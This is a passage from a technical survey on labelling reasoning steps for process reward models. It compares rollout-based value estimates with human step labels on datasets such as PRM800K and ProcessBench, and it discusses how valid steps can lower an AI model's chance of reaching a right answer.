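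The result also may not carry over to ordinary language models, which learn from text whose content usually bears on what follows. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) replaced a pretrained model's reasoning with random text of the same length, while keeping a short list of key insights from the original. This made the model's answers worse. If extra computation alone were enough, the random text should have done no harm. A model may be able to learn to benefit from irrelevant text, as the maze models perhaps did, but it doesn't do so automatically.

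### Rollouts on steps that people marked wrong

A direct test would take steps that people had marked invalid, run rollouts with the same completer from just before and just after each one, and report the change in how often the rollouts reach the right answer. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study is *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, by Sun, Du and colleagues (2025). They estimated two models' chances of success after each of 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K, weighting each rollout by the probability the model assigned to it. Some steps that people had marked incorrect still led to right answers, which confirms that the chance of a right answer can stay above zero after an invalid step.

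However, their measurement cannot show a rise at a single step. They divided the estimate after each step by the estimate from the problem alone, so the ratio reflects all the steps so far, including any good work before the error. Their published chart also caps the ratio at 1, so an invalid step that doubled the chance of success would look the same as one that left it unchanged.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measures accuracy at more points along each solution but has no human labels. The researchers took one wrong response to each of 131 MATH problems, cut it at every tenth of its length and ran 32 rollouts from each cut. They averaged the results across problems to see how accuracy declines as the model continues from longer prefixes of a wrong response. This average would hide a rise at any single step. Choosing only wrong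 responses also favours solutions in which value fell, the opposite of the selection effect in Bachmann and colleagues' correct solutions.

The missing experiment looks feasible, since PRM800K already contains the labels. With 128 rollouts on each side of a step, the number Bachmann and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.06, small enough to detect a change of 0.15 like the one at step B. The largest rises found among thousands of steps would still need to be confirmed with fresh rollouts, because they would be partly due to luck. The problems would also need to be ones the completer sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because if it always succeeds from the prefix before the error, no step can raise its chances.

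## How a valid step can lower the chance of a right answer

A solver can work forward from known facts or backward from the statement it has to prove. In both cases a valid step can lower the chance of a right answer, but for different reasons.

Working forward adds true statements to the known facts, and anything that could be proved before can still be proved afterward. A perfect solver with unlimited space would therefore be as likely to succeed after a valid step as before it. When a real solver's chance falls, the cause is some limit of that solver, such as weak algebra or a cap on how much it can write.

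Working backward means replacing the goal with new goals. The step is valid if the new goals together imply the old one. The old goal need not imply the new ones, so it may be true even though one of them is false. In that case, no solver can finish the proof from the new goals.

Solvers mostly work forward from the given facts on problems with a numerical answer, though they work backward from the goal whenever they write "it is enough to show that". Formal proofs contain far more of these backward steps.

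### A sound move that leaves a false goal

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean consists largely of *tactics*, commands that transform the current goal into simpler ones until none are left.

Suppose the goal is "3 is even or 3 is odd". An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so Lean has one tactic that replaces the goal with the first half and another that replaces it with the second. A prover that chooses the first half then has to prove that 3 is even. Lean accepts this step because a proof that 3 is even would prove the original statement. But 3 isn't even, so no further tactics can finish the proof from there unless the assumptions contradict each other.

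If a prover picks each half equally often, never goes back, and always proves that 3 is odd, its value is 0.5 at the start. Choosing the first half takes the value to 0, which is progress of $-0.5$, and choosing the second takes it to 1. In the running example, the valid step A (a correct relation with a long calculation ahead) lowered one solver's chance of a right answer but raised a better calculator's. Here, greater skill cannot help a prover that has chosen the first half, because that half has no proof.

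The same thing happens when a prover has to supply an intermediate object. To prove $2 \le 5$, it can look for a number $m$ with $2 \le m$ and $m \le 5$. Choosing $m = 3$ works, but choosing $m = 7$ leaves the false goal $7 \le 5$. Other backward moves are safe, such as splitting "P and Q" into the goals P and Q, which must both be true if the original is.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) makes the same distinction. Lean guarantees that each tactic is sound, but the proof is complete only if the whole sequence of tactics closes every goal.

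A bad choice does less harm when the prover can return to the earlier goal. A search program stores that goal and can try the other half later, so it loses only the time it spent on the half that failed. A language model that writes a whole proof before Lean checks any of it cannot go back in this way.

### Checking the move and estimating the goal

Lean can accept a step even if the new goals it creates are unprovable, so many search-based provers add a *critic*, a model trained to estimate how promising a goal is. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that uses a learned value function to guide its search over Lean tactics. In *VERITAS* (2026), the critic scores partial proofs that Lean has confirmed, and the search drops those rated infeasible. This saves time but risks discarding a provable goal.

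Kripner and Straka built a recent open system of this kind, which they describe in *NanoProof* (2026). It repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose an open goal in the search tree.
2. Have a language model propose tactics for it.
3. Run each tactic in Lean and discard the invalid ones.
4. Have the critic score the goals that remain, and use the scores to decide where to search next.

The prover needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves. *LeanTree* (2025) calls this an AND-OR search. A tactic that leaves many goals is therefore risky even when each goal looks easy. If it leaves four, and the prover has an independent 80 percent chance of proving each, its chance of proving all four is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

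The critic in NanoProof predicts how many levels of proof remain below a goal, which isn't quite the same as the probability of success. It learns from about 258,000 steps in human-written proofs, each labelled with its distance from the end, and later from proofs that the system finds itself. Since all of these proofs are finished, the training data seems to include no unprovable goals, and the critic's score for a goal like "3 is even" would be an extrapolation.

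With sixteen attempts per problem, NanoProof solved 50.8 percent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics. The strongest provers do much better. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6 percent for Seed-Prover, which relies on a large language model. They never ran NanoProof without its critic, so it's unclear from this result how much the critic's estimates helped. They note that BFS-Prover's developers, who use no learned critic, argue that a simpler search can do better when the model proposing tactics is strong enough.

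In one representative run of NanoProof, 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the prover was already trying to prove, so the program discarded them. In another measurement, the program could shorten 59 percent of proofs with more than one tactic by deleting redundant tactics. Lean had accepted all of these tactics as valid, so valid steps often contribute nothing to a proof. However, a wasted tactic lowers the chance of success only by using up search time.

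### A valid route that the solver cannot finish

In forward reasoning, a valid step probably hurts most often by committing the solver to something it does badly, as step A did for the first solver. The formula for progress in the previous section implies that a valid step lowers the chance of success exactly when the solver would do better, on average, from the other steps it might have written. This can happen even to a strong solver. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time after one correct method and 95 percent after another, choosing the first slightly lowers its chance of success.

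Some valid steps must have negative progress, meaning they lower the solver's chance of reaching the right answer. A solver's progress averages to zero over its own choices of next step. So if all the steps it might write at some point are valid but lead to different chances of success, at least one of them must lower its chance.

In human-labelled data, completers sometimes fail after correct steps, but the data don't show how often a valid step caused the failure. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested four models as completers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, if any. They gave each step a hard label based on eight rollouts. In some solutions, the first step labelled 0 was one that people had accepted. These false alarms occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved from scratch.

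In this study, people had judged whether the steps were valid. But an early alarm doesn't prove that a step lowered the chance of success. Suppose a completer has a 10 percent chance of success and correct steps leave that chance unchanged. After any given step, all eight rollouts will fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so a hard label will soon mark some valid step as an error. Ding and colleagues' false alarms probably include both steps that lowered the chance of success and steps after which it was low but unchanged.

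### True statements that lead the solver astray

A language model's next words depend on everything in the prefix, so a true but irrelevant statement can change what it does next. Suppose a box holds 12 red pens and 8 blue ones, each pen costs 2 dollars, and the problem asks for the cost of the red pens. A solver might correctly write "there are 20 pens in total," then multiply the most recent number by 2 and get 40 dollars instead of 24. A more careful solver would ignore the total and still get the right answer.

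Bachmann and colleagues looked for something similar in their rollouts from points along solutions to competition problems. They call an approach a *tangent* if it looks promising at first but leads to a dead end or a wrong answer. In one solution by Qwen2.5-7B, a tangent lowered the chance of success, and the model recovered when it identified the problem's symmetry in $x$ and $y$.

They then counted sharp drops in solutions that ended correctly. The share of solutions with such a drop varied widely:

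| Model | Correct solutions with a sharp drop |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% |

These figures leave out every solution in which the model never recovered. They also do not separate valid steps from invalid ones, because Bachmann and colleagues count "tangents or flaws" together. An unknown share of the drops must come from mistakes.

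They connect the high rate in reasoning models with overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer, discards it and tries a flawed alternative. The first harmful sentence in such a passage may contain no error. For example, "Let me try another approach" is hardly false, but it can lead the model away from the right answer it already had.

### Restatement and the length limit

Step C in the running example restated the problem. Its progress was zero, rather than negative, only because the example had no length limit. Suppose a solver has room for 1,000 more words and will need between 800 and 1,200 to finish. A 200-word restatement leaves room for only 800, so the solver will almost certainly run out of space. The harm depends on how close the solver is to its limit.

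Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, measured the effect of this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They limited each response to 8,192 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and examined the responses that reached the limit before the reasoning ended. In many of them, the model had already found the right answer but kept checking it until it ran out of space. The table gives their counts, and its last column is the product of the first two.

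| Problems | Responses cut off | Cut-off responses containing the right answer | As a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 351 of 480 | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 329 of 480 | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| AMC | 564 of 1,328 | 41.3% | 17.5% |
| MATH-500 | 525 of 8,000 | 30.7% | 2.0% |

The last column is roughly the most accuracy the model could have gained by stopping as soon as it had the right answer. It might sometimes have changed its answer later, but in a separate test on MATH-500 its first complete answer matched its final answer 96 percent of the time. In the cut-off responses that contained the right answer, an average of about 61 percent of the reasoning came after that answer.

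Chang and colleagues identified the superfluous text by its position after the answer and didn't check whether each sentence was true, so some of it may contain errors. That makes little difference to the length limit, because a correct check takes up as much space as a faulty one.

A solution can contain many superfluous steps without being harmed by them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an 86-step solution by DeepSeek-R1 in which a judge could recover the answer from the first step alone. In the remaining steps, the model derived the answer again in a dozen ways and questioned which base "log" meant. In a base-conversion problem, by contrast, the judge needed all 45 steps. These cases show which steps the judge needed, but they include no rollouts and no separate check of each step's validity, so they cannot show that a valid step lowered the chance of success.

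#### The stalled solutions in PRM800K

A solution can also stall even when a person approves every step. In the first phase of collecting PRM800K, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which are correct but make no progress.

A plausible explanation is that a model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. After several lines of restatement, it may mostly propose more restatement, leaving the labeller no positive step to choose. Lightman and colleagues did not test this. They also complained that the alternatives were repetitive and that labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions.

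The stalls may have delayed more solutions than they ruined, since about 85 percent of the solutions from this phase ended correctly. That figure overstates what the model would have managed alone, because labellers could write a step themselves when every candidate was bad. Unlike in most of the studies in this section, humans checked whether the steps were valid, but Lightman and colleagues ran no rollouts from these steps and didn't report how many solutions stalled. Their observation shows that approving correct steps one at a time doesn't guarantee an answer, but not that any particular neutral step made the answer less likely.

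### Finding the drop with rollouts

Researchers have also first located the points where success falls, then examined what the solver wrote there. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, the best-known early study of this kind, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, all written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and ran 64 rollouts from every token. They define a *critical token* as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5 percent for the rest of the solution.

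In 65 of the GSM8K solutions and 87 of the MATH solutions, this token differed from the one that people had marked as the error.

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

The bottom row fits the evidence on repair in the previous section, since the solver could still succeed for a while after its mistake. The top row seems to show that between a third and a half of these failures began with a valid step.

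That conclusion would be too strong, because a token is much smaller than a step. Suppose a problem calls for addition and the solver writes "12 − 5 = 8". The critical token might be the minus sign, while an annotator looking for a calculation error marks the 8, but both belong to the same invalid step. In an example from Lin and colleagues, every rollout failed after the word "owed", while choosing an alternative such as "paid" made success much more likely. A word like "owed" is neither true nor false until the sentence is finished, and Lin and colleagues didn't check whether the completed steps containing early critical tokens were valid.

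A critical token also marks the point where success has died out, which may come well after the point where it fell. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, therefore looked for the fall itself. They ran 64 rollouts from every token in 1,610 solutions by seven models, stopping early when a solution looked beyond rescue. A token counts as a *cliff* if the estimated chance of success drops across it by more than

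$$0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the drop, a measure of the noise expected from a limited number of rollouts. In practice the drop has to exceed at least 0.18. They found 709 cliffs in 358 solutions.

Fresh rollouts confirmed the effect. For Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to grade-school problems, 60 percent of new continuations starting just before the first cliff reached the right answer, compared with 23 percent of those starting just after it. The gap was much smaller for some other models. For Qwen3-4B on the same type of problem, the rates were 38 and 36 percent, based on only four solutions.

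Some cliffs are probably still noise. If the true chance of a right answer stayed at 0.5, random variation would make about 0.3 percent of tokens look like cliffs. This rate is far lower when the true chance is near zero or one. Ko and colleagues also found that checking every fourth token detected only 41 percent of the cliffs. They attribute this to real recoveries a few tokens later, but random drops would disappear in the same way. In either case, a drop at one token often doesn't show up over a whole step, so these counts can't be read as counts of harmful steps.

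The two examples they describe in detail differ in whether the cliff is an invalid step. In one, a model factorising 1,092 made an arithmetic mistake, writing a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there failed. In the other, Qwen3-4B was solving an AIME problem, and its estimated chance of reaching the right answer fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the solution's calculation error, a wrong value of 443. The chance later rose to 0.80 when the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic.

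The AIME example shows that a large drop can occur away from the visible error. It doesn't show whether the steps at those two tokens were valid, because Ko and colleagues didn't systematically label steps for correctness. But they released the rollout data for every token, so people could judge the steps around the 709 cliffs and count how many were valid.

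## How often human and rollout labels disagree

Rollout labels can disagree with human labels in two ways: a completer may reach the right answer after an invalid step, or keep failing after a valid one. Some of this disagreement follows from simple arithmetic. If a completer has value $v$ after a step and makes $K$ attempts from there, the step gets a positive hard label when at least one attempt succeeds. The probability of a positive label is therefore

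$$1-(1-v)^K.$$

Suppose $K = 8$. A valid step that leaves the completer with a value of 0.1 gets a positive hard label 57 percent of the time. An invalid step that the completer can sometimes repair, leaving a value of 0.2, gets one 83 percent of the time. The invalid step gets a positive label more often because the completer succeeds more often after it, not because of sampling noise.

### What more rollouts change

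More rollouts give a more precise estimate, but it is still an estimate of value. The table applies the formula to three invented steps.

| Step | Value | 1 rollout | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, but hard for the completer to finish | 0.10 | 10% | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Invalid, sometimes repaired | 0.20 | 20% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Invalid, rescued only by luck | 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |

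With 128 rollouts, the valid step almost always gets a positive label, as it should, but so does the repairable error. Even the error after which the completer reaches the right answer only once in a hundred attempts usually gets a positive label.

Soft labels (the share of rollouts that succeed) have a related problem. With eight rollouts per step, the valid step gets a higher soft label than the repairable error by chance about 17 percent of the time, and with 128 this falls to about 1 percent. The extra rollouts make the labels better estimates of value, but for this pair they also make the invalid step nearly certain to rank higher.

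A stricter cut-off for hard labels wouldn't help with this pair either, because the step with the higher value is more likely to meet any cut-off. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of stricter cut-offs with eight rollouts per step, and their reward models got worse as the cut-off rose. They therefore recommend labeling a step positive if any of its rollouts succeeds.

### Completers that are too weak or too strong

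Rollouts reveal an error only if the completer does noticeably worse after it. A very weak completer fails, and a very strong one succeeds, whether or not the step is valid. The values below are again invented, with eight rollouts per step.

| Completer | Value after a valid step | Value after an invalid step | Valid steps labelled positive | Invalid steps labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
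| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.005 | 15% | 4% |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 34% |
| Very strong | 0.98 | 0.70 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Soft labels preserve some of the difference for the strong completer (0.98 versus 0.70). That difference also disappears if the completer can repair or ignore every error.

Hard labels are most informative when the completer is of middling ability, but no model is middling on every problem. A model that always solves grade-school problems may almost never solve olympiad problems, so it will mark too many invalid steps as correct on grade-school problems and too many valid steps as incorrect on olympiad problems.

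### Rollout labels checked against PRM800K

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers in the Qwen2.5 family with human labels on steps from PRM800K. The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs. *Accuracy* is the share of steps on which the two labels agree. For one class of steps, *F1* combines the share of steps in that class that were given the right hard label with the share of steps given that label that belong in the class.

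| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Invalid steps caught (estimate) | Valid steps approved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 80% | 51% |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 62% | 71% |
| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 73% | 56% |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 68% | 65% |
| 7B-Instruct (general) | 0.610 | 0.521 | 42% | 80% |
| 14B-Instruct (general) | 0.610 | 0.551 | 48% | 74% |
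| 32B-Instruct (general) | 0.631 | 0.549 | 45% | 81% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published scores. They assume that F1 measures how well the labels identify invalid steps. The scores support this assumption, because F1 rose when Xie and colleagues discounted rollouts that had succeeded by correcting the step, which can only change labels from positive to negative. The rise would be impossibly large if F1 measured how well the labels identify valid steps. Under this assumption, between 45 and 59 percent of the tested steps were invalid, and the estimates use 50 percent.

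The completers' labels agreed with the human ones on 61 to 67 percent of steps and conflicted on the other 33 to 39 percent. A labeller who approved every step would score 50 percent if half the steps were invalid. Larger general models did little better than smaller ones. The 32-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 63 percent of steps, and the 7-billion and 14-billion models on 61 percent.

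Completers with similar accuracy made different mistakes. The general models accepted more than half of the invalid steps, as expected from completers that can recover from an error. The smallest mathematics model without instruction training rejected most invalid steps but also about half of the valid ones, as expected from the arithmetic for a weak completer. Changing the completer therefore seems mostly to replace one kind of mistake with the other.

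In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues found much higher agreement in a smaller check on PRM800K, with 50 sampled problems and eight rollouts per step.

| Completer | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.7% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because high agreement is easy to reach when most steps are correct, as they are in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues report that 76 percent of the dataset's labels are positive, 12 percent neutral and 12 percent negative. A labeller who approved every step without reading it would agree with the human labels 88 percent of the time if neutral steps count as correct, which is better than all four completers. The agreement falls to 76 percent, slightly worse than all four, if neutral steps count as incorrect. The 50 sampled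 problems may have had a different mix of labels.

The mix of steps may also explain most of the gap between the two studies. Under the estimates above, the general 32-billion-parameter model approves 81 percent of valid steps and catches 45 percent of invalid ones. If only 12 percent of steps were invalid, its accuracy would be

$$0.88 \times 0.81 + 0.12 \times 0.45 \approx 0.77,$$

which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. An accuracy figure for rollout labels therefore says little unless it comes with the share of steps that people marked wrong.

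### Where rollouts place the first error

Most reward-model data is labelled only up to the first error, so that error has to be located correctly, which is harder than labelling most steps correctly. Suppose a completer has a 0.3 chance of reaching the right answer from every step of a valid ten-step solution. With eight rollouts, each step has a 94 percent chance of a positive label, but the chance that all ten get one is only $0.942^{10} \approx 0.55$. Nearly half of such solutions would therefore have a valid step marked as an error.

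The false alarms that Ding and colleagues found on ProcessBench are mistakes of this kind. They occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. The group also studied the opposite mistake, in which rollouts place the first error later than people did. They had a completer attempt each problem 16 times from scratch to relate these mistakes to how well it could solve the problem.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, late placements were concentrated on problems it usually solved, which fits its better ability to correct errors. They were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

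Ding and colleagues then looked at problems that the completer solved at least 75 percent of the time. When rollouts detected an error on these problems but placed it at the wrong step, they usually placed it too late, and small misses were more common than large ones.

Rollout labels sometimes marked an entire solution correct when it contained an error. Among solutions marked correct, the share with an error was lower on problems that the completer usually solved. This is probably because solutions to easy problems contain fewer errors, even though a strong completer should more often reach the right answer despite an error.

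Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agree on the first error. This filter kept about 40 percent of some 860,000 solutions and half of a larger set of 3 million. These figures show how often the two automatic methods label a whole solution differently, but not which method was wrong, because the judge makes mistakes too.

### How common flawed positives are

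A flawed positive is a solution that reaches the right answer despite at least one invalid step. The best human count of these comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Ding and colleagues used. Zheng's team had twelve Qwen and Llama models solve problems from four collections, then asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in each solution.

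| Problems | Right-answer solutions examined | Share with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% |

The share rose with problem difficulty for all twelve models, and no model's share was notably higher than the others'. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend when people checked right-answer solutions from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have a lower share on the same problems.

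It would be easy to conclude that errors do less harm on harder problems. But the share of flawed positives also rises when solvers make errors more often, because fewer of their right answers then come from fully valid solutions. Let $a$ be a solver's accuracy and $f$ the share of its right answers that are flawed. If a fully valid solution always reaches the right answer, the chance of a right answer after an error is

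$$r = \frac{fa}{1 - a(1-f)}.$$

The numerator is the share of all solutions that are flawed positives, and the denominator is the share that contain an error. Suppose a solver gets 90 percent of GSM8K problems right and 30 percent of Omni-MATH problems right. With the flawed-positive rates in the table, $r$ is about 0.24 on GSM8K and 0.18 on Omni-MATH, so an error is slightly more likely to lead to a wrong answer on Omni-MATH, the harder set. Flawed positives still make up about fifteen times as large a share of right answers there and, with these assumed accuracies, about five times as large a share of all solutions.

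These values of $r$ are low, but hard labels would still miss many of the errors. If $r$ were 0.18 after every error, at least one of eight rollouts would reach the right answer about 80 percent of the time, and the hard label would then mark the flawed prefix correct. In practice, some errors prevent a right answer and others are harmless, so the average rate of such mislabeling would be lower.

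#### Counting wrong steps as well as solutions

A more recent count, from Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, includes solutions with wrong answers. It covers 997 of the 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, generated for problems from DAPO, a mathematics training set. A language model, not a person, judged whether each step was correct.

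| Final answer | Solutions | Solutions with a wrong step | Steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 194 | 1,928 | 1,578 (81.8%) | 350 (18.2%) |
| Wrong | 609 | 591 | 3,252 | 1,622 (49.9%) | 1,630 (50.1%) |

Exactly half of the right-answer solutions contained a step that the judge considered wrong. An outcome reward gives the 350 wrong steps in these solutions the same credit as the correct steps around them, and it gives 1,622 correct steps in wrong-answer solutions the same penalty as the errors. Labeling every step by its solution's final answer matches the judge's labels on only 62 percent of steps.

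The 49.9 percent figure depends on how the judge treated steps after an error. The judge assessed each step in light of those before it, so a step that correctly builds on an earlier mistake could count as correct. Under the convention that every step after the first error is wrong, the share of correct steps in wrong-answer solutions would be smaller.

The judge also seems to have missed some errors, because it found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers. Valid steps alone can't lead to a wrong answer unless the solution stopped early or the answer key was mistaken.

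On the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder test, the same model reached only four right answers, and the judge found no wrong steps in those solutions. Four solutions are too few to tell whether this differs from the trend in ProcessBench.

### Why an outcome-trained model can agree with step labels

An early result on grade-school math problems suggests that the two kinds of label can agree more often than these counts imply. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-supervised reward model agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They found this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be specific to their dataset, GSM8K.

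Averaging is a likely explanation. Suppose a five-step solution has its first mistake at step 4 and ends with a wrong answer. Under the labelling scheme that Uesato and colleagues used, the human labels are "correct" for steps 1 to 3 and "incorrect" for steps 4 and 5. The outcome labels are "incorrect" for all five steps because the final answer is wrong.

However, the reward model has learned from many solutions, and most of those that began with valid steps reached the right answer. Suppose it predicts an 80 percent chance of success after each of the first three steps and 5 percent after each of the last two. If predictions above 50 percent count as "correct", its labels match all five human labels but only two of the five outcome labels. The model has learned to predict success, but on this problem the steps it rates above 50 percent are also the valid ones.

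Grade-school problems favour this result in two ways. Solvers usually succeed from a sound prefix, which puts the predictions for valid steps above 50 percent. The fine-tuned model Uesato and colleagues used got about 78 percent of test problems right when they took its most common answer to each. Errors also seldom lead to right answers, which keeps the predictions for invalid steps below 50 percent. In the ProcessBench count, few GSM8K solutions with right answers contained errors.

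On a harder problem, a solver might succeed only 30 percent of the time from a sound prefix. An accurate value model would predict 30 percent for the first three steps and 5 percent for the last two. Because all five are below 50 percent, its predictions would match every outcome label but only two of the human labels. The finding is therefore weak evidence that outcome labels can replace human labels on difficult mathematics.

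The choice of solutions may also have affected the result. When collecting human labels for training, Uesato and colleagues chose problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong. They describe the same procedure for their validation set. If they chose its problems this way too, the model's true chance of success was probably below 50 percent even before its first mistake. An accurate value model would then have marked many valid opening steps as incorrect. A less accurate value model that couldn't recognise these problems as difficult would have predicted the higher success rate typical of the dataset, and so agreed better with the human labels.

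### How far people agree with one another

The comparisons so far treat human labels as the standard, but on hard problems people often disagree about where the first error is. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and, if they disagreed, added more, up to five in total, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that were kept.

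| Problems | First three agreed, solution has no error | First three agreed, solution has an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because the experts had to choose the same step, whereas for a correct solution they only had to find nothing wrong. These figures also leave out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of all solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts could agree. If the discarded solutions count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46 percent of all solutions.

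The experts found it hard to judge solutions to problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. In PRM800K, labellers saw only the correct final answer.

Discarding disputed solutions probably makes the flawed-positive rates in ProcessBench too low. Experts are more likely to disagree about a solution with a subtle error than about one with no error, so flawed solutions should be more common among those discarded than among those kept. The rates are best read as measuring only errors that several experts could independently find in the same place.

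The rule for combining verdicts matters on easy problems as well. Uesato and colleagues had two people check right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and calculated the share with a mistake in two ways. For two of the models they tested, both using majority voting to choose an answer, the results were:

| Model | Both raters found a mistake | At least one rater did | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 4.8% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
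| Prompted with examples, then trained on final answers | 7.9% | 31.7% | 19.8% |

The choice of rule changes the flawed-positive rate about fourfold, which complicates comparisons over time. The rate averaged 11.4 percent in 2022 and was 3.5 percent in ProcessBench two years later, but ProcessBench required three experts to agree. Under the stricter rule, the 2022 figure is 4.8 percent, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the difference in rules.

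#### True statements without a justification

Some disagreement comes from how an error is defined rather than from carelessness. The hardest case is a step that states something true without adequately justifying it. In step B of the running example, for instance, the solver checks two terms and then claims a general pattern.

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues count unwarranted assumptions as errors, along with missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. Step B breaks this rule whether or not the pattern is real. If the pattern is real, the step could still pass the test Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, though a PRM800K labeller would probably reject it.

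More of the same solutions will count as flawed positives under a stricter definition. This may partly explain why the rates in ProcessBench rise so steeply with difficulty. Grade-school answers usually come from short calculations that leave little to justify, whereas an olympiad solution can state the right answer after checking a few cases, without proving it. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask their experts to record the type of each error, so it's unclear from their data how many of the flawed positives had gaps of this kind.

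The definition also affects how accurate rollout labels appear. Eight rollouts from step B nearly always include a success, so the step gets a positive hard label. If the pattern is real, that label is wrong by the ProcessBench definition and can be right by the one Uesato and colleagues used.

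## What reward models learn from each kind of label

Labels with many errors can still produce a useful reward model if the errors average out in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing reward models trained on rollout labels, judge labels and human labels. The model trained on rollout labels was the best of the three at choosing solutions with right answers, and the model trained on human labels was the worst. This ranking was reversed when the models had to locate errors.

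### Two tests with opposite rankings

All three models started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues replaced its output layer with one that scores each step. They trained the first model on rollout labels for about 860,000 solutions by Qwen models. They trained the second on the same solutions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the steps. They trained the third on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset.

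The first test is *best-of-8*. A policy writes eight solutions to each problem in seven collections. The reward model scores every step, and the test selects the solution with the highest product of step scores. The test checks only whether that solution's final answer is right, so a right answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as a success.

The second test is ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A reward model's answer is the first step whose score falls below a cut-off. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model picks exactly the step that the experts marked, and $b$ is the share of correct solutions it clears, its score is

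$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This F1 combines different quantities from the F1 in the previous section. It heavily penalises one-sided models. For example, a model that approves everything has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so it scores zero.

| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
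| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Rollout (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The last row shows a fourth model, trained on rollout labels from the public Math-Shepherd data. It did worst on both tests, so rollout labels don't guarantee a good result in best-of-8.

No reward model in the table beat majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2 percent. At least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7 percent of the time, so a better reward model could have scored higher.

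#### How much the best-of-8 ranking means

The human-trained model scores 16 points higher than the rollout-trained one on ProcessBench but only one point lower in best-of-8. Most of that point comes from one collection, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained model scored 41.9 percent and the human-trained one 37.1. Without Minerva Math, the average gap is about 0.4 points. In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues found a slightly larger gap, 1.1 points, between hard and soft versions of the same rollout labels.

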